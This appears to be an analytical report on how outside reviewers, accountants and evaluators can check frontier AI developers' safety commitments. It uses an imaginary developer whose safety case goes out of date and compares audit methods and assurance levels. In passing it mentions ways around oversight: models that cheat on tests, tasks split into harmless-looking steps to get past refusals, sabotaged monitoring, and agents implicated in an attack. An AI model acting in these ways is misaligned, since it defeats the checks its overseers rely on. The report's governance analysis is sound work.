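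A generalist who borrows expertise has to choose an expert whose work they cannot fully assess. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators' results are difficult to compare because the field has no technical standards. If two evaluators disagree about a model, an accountant may not be able to tell whether one made a mistake or they measured different things. Even a single evaluator can get very different results from the same record, as METR did when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways.

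A generalist can at least check an expert evaluator's incentives by finding out who pays the evaluator, whether the developer can edit the findings and whether the evaluator depends on the developer for future work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about losing access to developers if they are too critical. California's new registry of evaluators and standards for verification organisations may make some of these checks easier. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Shared results would probably help a generalist more than a list of credentials, since rival evaluators are well placed to find flaws.

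Agreement among experts is reassuring only if they reached their conclusions independently. Few organisations can do this work, so panel members may share methods, clients and blind spots. When panel members disagree, a generalist reviewer who cannot resolve the dispute should report it instead of siding with the most confident expert.

Homewood and colleagues warn that in a joint team, employees may not know which firm is responsible for what, and that shared accountability can make it harder to fix any problems the review finds. For example, an accounting firm might confirm that the developer ran a test before release, while an evaluation firm confirms that the test was well designed. If neither checks that the engineers ran the version the evaluators had approved, both firms' statements could be true even if the developer ran the wrong test.

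Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in security reviews. A conventional security firm might check whether an outsider could steal a developer's secrets, but not whether someone could tamper with the data used to train its models. They want a lead auditor to see the findings of every security assessment, including those the developer commissioned separately, and look for gaps between them. A lead auditor who knows little about AI could read all the reports without noticing that nobody had checked the training data.

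## How is a vague commitment turned into something that can be checked?

Before a reviewer can check a vague commitment, somebody has to decide what would count as keeping it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: the reviewer can grade the commitment as written, test a list of specific controls derived from it, or grade the maturity of the processes behind it. In a fourth approach, common in the nuclear and aviation industries, the developer must argue that its system is safe enough, and the reviewer looks for flaws in the argument.

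Engineers use the term "safety case" for a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). A safety case can go out of date, so a developer might also promise to keep it accurate after release.

Suppose a developer makes this promise and, in January, releases a model with a safety case concluding that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended company by itself. In the tests supporting that conclusion, the model worked for up to an hour with a few basic tools and failed. In April the developer launches a product in which the same model can work for two days and use many more tools, and nobody reruns the tests. With the new tools, the model could now carry out the attack, but neither the developer nor the reviewer who arrives in July knows this.

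### Grading the commitment as written

The method that takes the least work uses the developer's commitment, as worded, as the criterion. The reviewer gives the developer a pass or fail, or chooses from a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant.

The reviewer would ask for the safety case, its revision history and an interview with the person who maintains it. One reviewer might reason that the model did fail the January tests, so every statement in the document is still true, and mark the developer compliant. Another might mark the developer non-compliant because an accurate safety case has to describe the product people are actually using. The word "accurate" allows both readings, and someone who sees only the grade cannot tell which one the reviewer chose.

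Homewood and colleagues point out that outsiders find these results easy to understand, because each grade matches a line in the published framework. But the grades do little to help the developer improve its processes.

### Testing a list of controls

A control framework replaces a broad promise with specific things to check. The developer, or a professional services firm it hires, first writes down objectives, which are the outcomes required to keep the commitment. It then identifies existing controls that support those objectives, designs any that are missing and puts them into practice before the review. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and reports any deviations. Auditors already work this way in finance and technology.

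Homewood and colleagues give five mock controls for the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after deployment. The table applies them to the imaginary developer.

| Control | Evidence the reviewer might request | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Two team members are designated safety-case monitors | Record of their appointment | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol and recent on-call logs | Yes |
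| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | A sample of feedback tickets | Yes |
| Staff review the threat model every quarter | Minutes of the last two reviews | Yes |
| Staff hold a safety-case meeting after each release | Minutes of the April meeting | Yes |

The developer passes every control and is judged compliant, but the objective has not been met. The control required only that the monitors hold a meeting. They met in April, noted that the model itself had not changed, and did not revise the safety case.

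Sampling adds a separate risk, which is that the reviewer may miss every faulty control. Suppose a developer has 60 controls and six of them do not work. A reviewer who tests ten at random has about a 32% chance of missing all six (54/60 × 53/59 × ... × 45/51). Testing 20 reduces that to about 8%. Testing all the controls would not help the imaginary developer, though, because the control it needs was never written.

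A better list could have caught the failure, for example by requiring staff to rerun the tests whenever the model gained new tools or more working time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, similarly requires a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for accepting the risk to complete a full risk assessment before making the change available. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate the failure. Homewood and colleagues also warn that rigid controls can make it harder for a developer to respond to new risks.

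### Grading the maturity of a process

A maturity framework grades how well a developer runs a process. The developer or a firm it hires lists the processes needed to keep the commitment, describes what each would look like at several levels of maturity and sets a target level. The developer is compliant if its processes reach the target. Software developers use these frameworks widely, particularly on technology projects for the US federal government, but reviewers rarely use them to assess compliance.

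The example from Homewood and colleagues concerns a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. The last column adapts their five levels to the safety case.

| Level | Forecasting capability thresholds | Keeping the safety case accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | The developer makes few or no forecasts | Staff revise the case only after something goes wrong |
| 2. Repeatable | Staff follow a described process at regular intervals | Staff follow written steps after each release |
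| 3. Defined and managed | Staff follow a full process consistently, and managers use the forecasts in decisions about preparedness | Staff follow a full process consistently, and managers use the results in release decisions |
| 4. Sustained | The developer tracks how accurate its forecasts were and uses outside feedback | The developer tracks how long outdated assumptions go unnoticed |
| 5. Optimised | Forecasts consistently match those of the best forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate the scores | Outside tests confirm that staff catch nearly all outdated assumptions |

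The reviewer would ask for the written procedure, records of several rounds of review and interviews with the managers who approve releases. The usual target is level 3, which the imaginary developer could reach because its staff follow the same procedure every time and managers read the results. However, the procedure covers only changes to the model itself, so the staff consistently miss changes to its tools.

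In the forecasting example, the developer does not have to track its accuracy until level 4, so it could meet the usual target of level 3 with a disciplined process that produced bad forecasts. At level 5, a reviewer can recalculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to something that then happens scores 0.04 for that forecast.

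Homewood and colleagues conclude that maturity frameworks probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, because the developer must define several levels when only one corresponds to compliance. They may also steer a developer towards continual process improvements when it needs a single fix. The imaginary developer, for instance, needs to rerun its tests.

### Attacking the argument in a safety case

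The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts.

- The scope describes the system, its safeguards, who can use it and the assumptions behind the case.
- The objectives define what "safe enough" means.
- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports the arguments, for example with test results or reports from outside experts.

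Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, even allowing for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. If either allowance is exceeded, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sufficient. The probability would be extremely hard to establish for a real model, but the allowances would be much easier to check.

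A reviewer assessing the imaginary developer would start with the weakest step in its argument. The model failed to carry out the attack in one-hour tests with basic tools, but that may not show it is safe when it can work for two days with better ones. The reviewer would request the current product's settings, a list of changes since January and the original results, and then ask the developer to rerun the tests. Until it does, the reviewer would conclude that the developer has not shown its product to be safe enough. The reviewer doesn't need to find that the attack is possible to conclude this.

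This method would therefore catch the failure that the controls and the maturity levels missed. A strict reviewer grading the original wording might also catch it, but only if they read "accurate" the right way. A reviewer without AI expertise could notice that the April product falls outside the January scope, but would need a specialist to judge whether the difference mattered and whether the new tests were any good.

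The method also checks compliance and adequacy together, because a reviewer cannot decide whether a safety case is still accurate without judging whether its argument still works. It could help with commitments such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. The developer would have to explain why its safeguards are sufficient, and the reviewer could dispute specific steps in the explanation.

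Other industries have long used safety cases. The UK formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). After accidents in several industries between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Critics of safety cases say they can create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write and review.

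Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start developing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature instead treats it as a justification that the developer writes around the time of release. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passed its flight tests without crashing.

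A safety case can become "paper safety", merely confirming a decision the company has already made, or it can go unused after approval. It can also lack an argument. In one published AI template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it. A reviewer can dispute the test results but has no reasoning to challenge.

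Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection only if the developer is willing to record evidence against its own conclusion.

### Choosing a method

| | Commitment as written | Controls | Maturity levels | Safety case |
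|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the imaginary developer | Depends on the meaning of "accurate" | Compliant | Compliant at level 3 | Not shown to be safe enough |
| Cost | Low | Moderate for a short list, high for a full one | High, and continuing if processes must keep improving | High for the developer and the reviewer |
| Expertise the reviewer needs | Depends on the commitment | Audit skills to test the list, AI expertise to spot gaps in it | Experience of assessing processes, and some AI expertise | Deep expertise in AI and the specific risk |
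| Who writes the criteria | Nobody, so the reviewer interprets the wording | Usually the developer or a firm it hires | Usually the developer or a firm it hires | The developer writes the case, and the reviewer decides what would defeat it |
| How it goes wrong | Reviewers apply different readings without explaining them | The list omits the control that matters | Staff carry out a flawed process consistently | The developer writes a persuasive case for a decision it has already made |

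For a first, minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the commitments as written. A more ambitious developer could write a short list of controls for its key commitments and expand it later. They note that controls may not work well if the reviewer can see only high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, because testing a control usually requires more detailed evidence.

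Regulators face a related choice between setting specific rules and asking for safety cases. Buhl and colleagues find that neither is clearly better in general. Specific rules are easier to enforce consistently and usually cheaper for developers to follow, but they go out of date and give developers little reason to invent better safeguards. Safety cases let developers use new methods, but regulators have to judge each case individually, may approve a bad one, and may come to depend on the industry for their knowledge of safety practices. Safety cases make more sense when experts cannot yet specify adequate rules, developers know much more than regulators, and only a few well-funded companies are involved. Buhl and colleagues think these conditions probably hold for the most advanced AI.

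However, a regulator that knows too little to write good rules will also find it hard to judge a safety case. A sensible compromise would be to use controls for routine duties, such as holding meetings and keeping records, and to use safety cases only for the few commitments that promise an outcome. The reviewer could then spend most of its experts' limited time on the arguments that matter most.

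### Who should write the criteria

A developer knows its own systems best and can write controls that its staff can follow, but it can also choose controls it already passes. This conflict of interest has already arisen with online platforms, which wrote some of the benchmarks for their own audits under EU law.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set the criteria instead of just validating the approach a company has chosen. They also want to protect the criteria from gaming. This makes it harder for a developer to choose the standards it is judged by, but two auditors might set very different criteria, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

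A third body can write one set of criteria for every developer, which makes results easier to compare. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter over nine months, with feedback from developers and civil society. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and partly on California's SB 53.

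Even a third body may let the developer set the hardest criteria. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. The final text is quite specific about procedure. For example, developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. But each developer defines its own risk tiers, which only have to be appropriate, measurable and based on model capabilities.

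OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its cybersecurity tiers as measurable thresholds. A model reaches the second tier if, for example, it can automate entire cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Two reviewers could easily disagree about which targets are reasonably hardened, so the tier still needs a more specific test.

Small changes in wording can also matter when a developer adapts another body's criteria. The Code and OpenAI's framework both cover the imaginary developer's problem, because they deal with updating the report that justifies a model's release.

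| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What happens every six months | The developer provides an updated report on its most capable models | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Its capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Its capabilities have not materially changed |
| Examples of changes that call for an earlier update | Further training, new tools, more computing power during use, changes in use, incidents and near misses, and developments that undermine earlier tests | Further training that materially changes capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents |

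Affordances are, roughly, what a model's surroundings allow it to do, including through its tools. If the imaginary developer followed the Code, it clearly could not use the exception for an unchanged model once it had the April product. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could argue that no update was necessary because the model's underlying capabilities were the same. A critic could reply that the new integration materially increased the risk, but showing this would require an assessment nobody had done. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary, so its full framework may follow the Code more closely.

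### Drafting a commitment that a reviewer can check

A developer can make all four methods easier to apply by replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments, as Homewood and colleagues recommend. OpenAI, for example, writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It would comply even if it consulted no one. It could instead commit to obtaining written opinions from two outside experts before release if a model scores within ten points of the threshold on a named test. To check compliance, a reviewer would then need only the score, the two opinions and their dates.

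An if-then commitment can be checked only if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. A promise beginning "if a model has long-range autonomy" would have done little to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had no robust test for that ability.

The most useful conditions to state in a safety case are those that would make it invalid. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and to update their report if one occurs. The imaginary developer could have written in January that its case would no longer be valid if the model gained new tools or could work for more than an hour. In July, a reviewer with no AI expertise could have compared that sentence with the product's settings and found the problem in minutes. Experts would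 already have done the difficult work of deciding which changes mattered. This would not replace later expert review, because nobody can list every such change in advance.

Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to auditors' own conclusions. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and those findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

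Some thresholds and safeguards will have to change as research advances. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected the security measures at each level "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer expecting such changes name the sources it will rely on, such as security reports from leading think tanks, explain how it will decide which measures to adopt, and assign someone to implement them. A reviewer could then check whether that person had considered a new report when it came out. It would help to add a deadline and require the developer to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation, because otherwise it could read every report and adopt nothing.

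A developer can also record how it interprets an ambiguous clause and give the dated record to the reviewer before release. OpenAI explained its reading of the disputed autonomy clause in the system card for the release that the clause affected. An earlier record would have shown whether that reading came before the model. Critics could also have challenged the reading before a launch depended on it, though recording it would not have made it correct.

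Finally, Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that still need to be made specific enough to check. For the imaginary developer, reviewers might list the word "accurate" and ask whether it covers changes to a model's tools. Publishing the list would stop readers from assuming that the developer had passed on every point the reviewers did not criticise. It would also give the developer specific wording to fix before the next review. If the same commitment appeared on the list year after year, readers could reasonably ask whether the developer was unable to define it or preferred to keep it vague.

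## How much confidence can a reviewer express without settled criteria?

Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a reviewer should not give an opinion without suitable criteria, a rule that would stop many reviews of AI commitments before they began. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote this international standard for accountants checking anything other than past financial accounts, such as a company's sustainability record or its compliance with a law. An AI evaluator such as METR does not have to follow it and can publish its expert judgement in whatever form it likes.

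An accountant must judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the job. If they are unsuitable and the client cannot improve them, the accountant must refuse to give assurance unless a law requires the review. In that case, the accountant may not state in the report that the review followed the standard. An accountant who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing. One who stays must issue a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion.

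The IAASB uses customer satisfaction to show why criteria matter. One reviewer might count the complaints a company resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. The same company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Testing a vague commitment against the standard

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor whether their AI systems follow human intentions and values. Suppose an accountant had to decide whether one of the companies had kept this pledge, with only that description as the criterion. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria.

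| Characteristic | What suitable criteria do | How the pledge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps readers make decisions | Weak. A company could monitor its systems diligently, find constant misbehaviour and still keep the pledge |
| Completeness | Cover everything that could reasonably affect those decisions | Poor. It leaves open whether models used only inside the company count, and how much of their activity the company must monitor |
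| Reliability | Let different reviewers reach reasonably consistent results | Poor. If a model cheats on a test, one reviewer might say it ignored its developer's intentions and another that it pursued the goal it was given |
| Neutrality | Produce information free from bias | Doubtful. The company can decide whose values count, and choose ones its models already follow |
| Understandability | Produce information that readers can understand | Doubtful. The words are familiar, but a reader could take "compliant" to mean that the systems are safe |

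The IAASB leaves the relative importance of these characteristics to professional judgement, so an accountant could tolerate some weakness. But it also says that "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria, and the pledge looks like such a description.

The accountant could still review part of the pledge, for example by checking whether the company's monitoring software covered every AI agent its staff used in October. The standard allows this if suitable criteria exist for that part, though the accountant may have to explain in the report that it does not cover the rest.

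Somebody could also write better criteria. Accountants may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised body of experts with a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. They could probably presume this about the procedural rules that independent experts drafted for the EU's Code of Practice. It would be less safe to presume it about the risk tiers, which each developer defines for itself.

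Sustainability reporting went through a similar stage. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of accountants (ICPAK), reports that a lack of specific guidance made reviews inconsistent and their results harder to compare. The IAASB has since written a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000.

### What a reviewer can issue

The imaginary developer from the previous section had promised to keep its safety case accurate. Suppose it replaces this with a promise that is easier to check: it will rerun five named cyberattack tests before releasing any product that gives its model new tools. It releases twelve such products over the next year. Depending on the evidence and the terms of the job, a reviewer might issue any of several conclusions.

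| Type of report | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer reran the five tests before each of the twelve releases, in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the developer released a product without rerunning the tests." |
| Qualified opinion | "Except for two products whose records we could not obtain, in our opinion the developer reran the tests before each release." |
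| Agreed procedures, no opinion | "We compared the dates on twelve test reports with the release dates, and each report was earlier than the release." |
| Disclaimer of opinion | "We could not obtain the test records, so we express no opinion on whether the developer reran the tests." |

Reasonable assurance is the strongest of these levels, but it is not certainty, because reviewers test samples and rely on judgement. For limited assurance, reviewers answer the same question with less work. A reviewer who interviewed two managers and one who also read half the logs could both write that nothing suggesting a breach came to their attention. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

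A reviewer gives a qualified opinion when a problem affects only part of the subject. If the problem is pervasive, the reviewer gives an adverse opinion when the evidence shows the claim is wrong, or a disclaimer when there is too little evidence to tell. Auditors of online platforms have issued disclaimers under EU law.

In an agreed-procedures report, the reviewer and the client agree on the steps in advance, and the reviewer reports only what those steps find. This may be the most honest option for a vague commitment, because the reviewer can check facts, such as whether one date came before another, without deciding what "sufficiently" means. However, the client can leave out a step that might reveal a problem, and readers may infer a favourable opinion that the reviewer never gave.

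The IAASB does not allow a reviewer to offer limited assurance as a compromise when the criteria are vague. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, since doing less work does not make "human values" any easier to define. A reviewer also may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they could not get enough evidence.

Even the strongest sample conclusion in the table covers only whether the developer ran the five tests, not whether they were the right tests, which is a question of adequacy.

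### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI audits, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the developer's word | Scope | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Heavy | One system, over a few weeks or months | Cannot detect intentional concealment |
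| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, computing records, safety cases and staff interviews | Moderate: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | Can detect cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Low: auditors verify every material part of the safety case | The whole company, over several years | Can detect most concealment, but not collusion or sabotaged monitoring |
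| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Minimal: auditors assume that the developer may cheat | The whole company, continuously | Can detect even fairly small secret training runs, but not entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, according to estimates made with "very high uncertainty". The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

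In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon.

Later pilots have gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, whereas an AAL-1 audit concentrates on one system and reveals little about the rest of the company. But METR's assessment window was only a month, and an AAL-2 audit takes several months.

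Anthropic went further in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk evaluators use. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

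This looks like a strong version of AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and because AAL-3 requires several auditors working over several years. AAL-3 auditors must also be funded by someone other than the developer. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

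OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they do not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The January judgement about the top two levels therefore still seems right, although best current practice is now closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

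The levels grade the strength of the evidence but do not supply the missing standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most advanced AI. In their sample conclusions, the AAL-3 auditor reports no secret training runs above "the agreed threshold", and the AAL-4 auditor confirms compliance with "the agreed restrictions", so the threshold and restrictions must be agreed before either auditor can reach a conclusion. The AAL-1 auditor finds no evidence that a system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", but two auditors could disagree about what both "reliably" and "novel" mean.

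Even an AAL-4 audit could not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which turned on the meaning of a clause and a missing test.

The names of the levels add to the confusion. Accountants cannot give limited assurance without suitable criteria, but AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance" and has no such condition. A reader who knows the term from accounting could easily assume that AAL-1 requires suitable criteria too.

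Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution by having evaluators verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. A specific claim gives the evaluator a criterion. But the developer writes the claim, and the easiest claims to verify may be the most modest.

### When a finding should expire

An accountant's report covers events up to its date. The IAASB does not require the accountant to keep checking after that, though they must respond if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report. This works well enough for a sustainability report on a year that has ended, but an AI product can change within days.

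If a reviewer establishes that a developer ran a test on 3 March, that will always be true. But a finding that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, or that a filter blocks dangerous requests, describes the present and could be wrong by the following week.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions fail, and they call one way of doing this "live certification". Each record would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model, and a material change would flag or downgrade the finding until someone reviewed it. They would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the live product automatically. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

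Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to require a new review. These rules would be a reasonable start.

| Change | Effect on earlier findings |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model or trains the old one further | Findings about its abilities and behaviour lapse |
| The same model gains new tools, memory or working time | Findings about what the product can do lapse |
| The developer loosens a filter or monitors less activity | Findings about safeguards lapse |
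| Researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities | Findings that a model lacks an ability need a new test |
| A serious incident occurs | The reviewer suspends any finding that the incident appears to contradict |
| The developer rewrites its commitment | Findings remain valid for the old wording only |

The last rule would often matter. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy several times in 2026 but plans only about one compliance review a year. By August, a January report might describe promises that the company had since changed.

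These rules would make reviews useless if applied too strictly. If every minor adjustment voided a finding, few findings would last a week, and hardly anyone could afford to repeat a million-dollar audit after each one. A developer might also delay a security fix to keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. Reviewers could let findings stand after a fix that only tightens safeguards, and check the fix at the next scheduled review.

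### How readers mistake a narrow report for general approval

A finding can be current and correct but still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as if it applied to the whole.

An auditor might establish that a developer's main product is well controlled, even though the developer's staff use a riskier model that nobody has audited. The product might also have excellent security while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the product's safeguards. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help if software splits the task into many harmless-looking steps.

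The attack on Hugging Face shows what a narrow test can miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in saying this. But the agents did run on experimental models inside OpenAI, and a reviewer who found no problems in a publicly available model would have learned nothing about them.

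Even within its scope, a test may not predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the settings tested.

Readers may also see only some of the reports. According to Infobae, Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. A reader who sees a favourable report from that tier cannot tell whether the company held back a less favourable one.

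In its accounting standard, the IAASB suggests that an accountant hired to review one programme consider whether the client has more significant programmes with worse results that it is not reporting, and whether it plans to use the accountant's name inappropriately. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what it excluded and why, including anything the developer refused to show.

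Many people will see only the conclusion, quoted in a press release or a news story, so a list of exclusions won't help them. The sample AAL-1 conclusion begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", a phrase a developer could easily cut when quoting it. A reviewer could make that harder by building the limit into the main claim: "Three weeks of testing was too short to rule out that the system can assist with novel cyberattacks, but we found no evidence that it can."

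## Why does checking drift towards what is easy to observe?

Anthropic's 2024 evaluations finished late, and some of them left out basic techniques. The omissions were probably the more serious lapse, but noticing them required understanding the tests, while the delay could be found by checking dates. An outside reviewer with a fixed budget is therefore likely to find more missed deadlines than bad tests, and a developer that knows this has a good reason to be punctual. Checking can drift this way even if both act in good faith.

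### Why reviewers prefer documents

Documents are easy to inspect. Homewood and colleagues point out that senior staff can handle requests for organisation charts and board minutes, and that the reviewer doesn't need access to live systems. A deeper review requires the developer's engineers to prepare test environments, and may require its lawyers to supervise what the engineers disclose. Reviewers usually charge for their time, so a client that wants a smaller bill also has a reason to limit them to documents.

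Findings about documents are also easier to defend. Suppose a reviewer writes that a safety report is dated 3 March, and in April somebody uses the model in a cyberattack. The statement about the date is still true. If the reviewer had written that the developer's test was good enough to detect whether the model could help with cyberattacks, lawyers and journalists would ask why it had said so. A reviewer worried about being sued therefore has a reason to prefer statements that later events can't contradict. It also has a reason to use the same checklist as its competitors, so it can argue that any competent firm would have done the same.

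Criticising a developer carries risks too. A reviewer that wrongly calls a developer non-compliant gives it undeserved bad publicity, and the developer will probably fight back. The developer can't easily dispute a missing signature, but if the commitment is vague, the reviewer has to choose a reading before it can find a breach, as anyone judging the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to do. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of very vague commitments can become box-ticking exercises.

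Auditors also want large clients to rehire them, and Homewood and colleagues expect smaller audit firms to feel this pressure more because each client provides more of their income. A client can fix missing meeting minutes in an afternoon, but a finding that its main safety test is inadequate might delay a product. Auditors have a reputation to protect, since companies usually look for highly reputable ones, but an auditor that approves an inadequate test for a rare danger may never be found out.

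These habits can become harder to change over time. The easiest way to start this year's review is to reuse last year's checklist, so a question missing from the first review may never be asked.

### How rewards for visible work can crowd out the rest

The developer's side of the problem resembles a dispute over teachers' pay. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this dispute to introduce its theory. Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. The paper shows mathematically when the opponents would be right.

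The following illustration is a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers. A developer does two kinds of safety work. Observed effort, *m*, includes running the promised tests on time and documenting them. Unobserved effort, *u*, includes looking for ways those tests might miss a dangerous ability. The cost to the developer is:

cost = (m² + u²)/2 + g·m·u

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number *g* describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If *g* is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, perhaps because the same few engineers do both. If *g* is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier, as when good test logs help engineers investigate a strange result.

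The developer receives a reward *r*, such as a better reputation or a lower risk of fines, for each unit of observed effort. No outsider rewards unobserved effort, but the developer itself values it at *k* per unit, because it may sincerely want its models to be safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without extra pay.

The developer chooses *m* and *u* to make r·m + k·u minus the cost as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of effort would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

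r = m + g·u

k = u + g·m

Solving these two equations gives:

m = (r − g·k)/(1 − g²)

u = (k − g·r)/(1 − g²)

These formulas apply when *g* is between −1 and 1 and neither effort comes out negative. In the table, *k* is 1 and the reward increases.

| Reward *r* | *m* if the work competes (g = 0.5) | *u* if the work competes (g = 0.5) | *m* if the work is complementary (g = −0.5) | *u* if the work is complementary (g = −0.5) |
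|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
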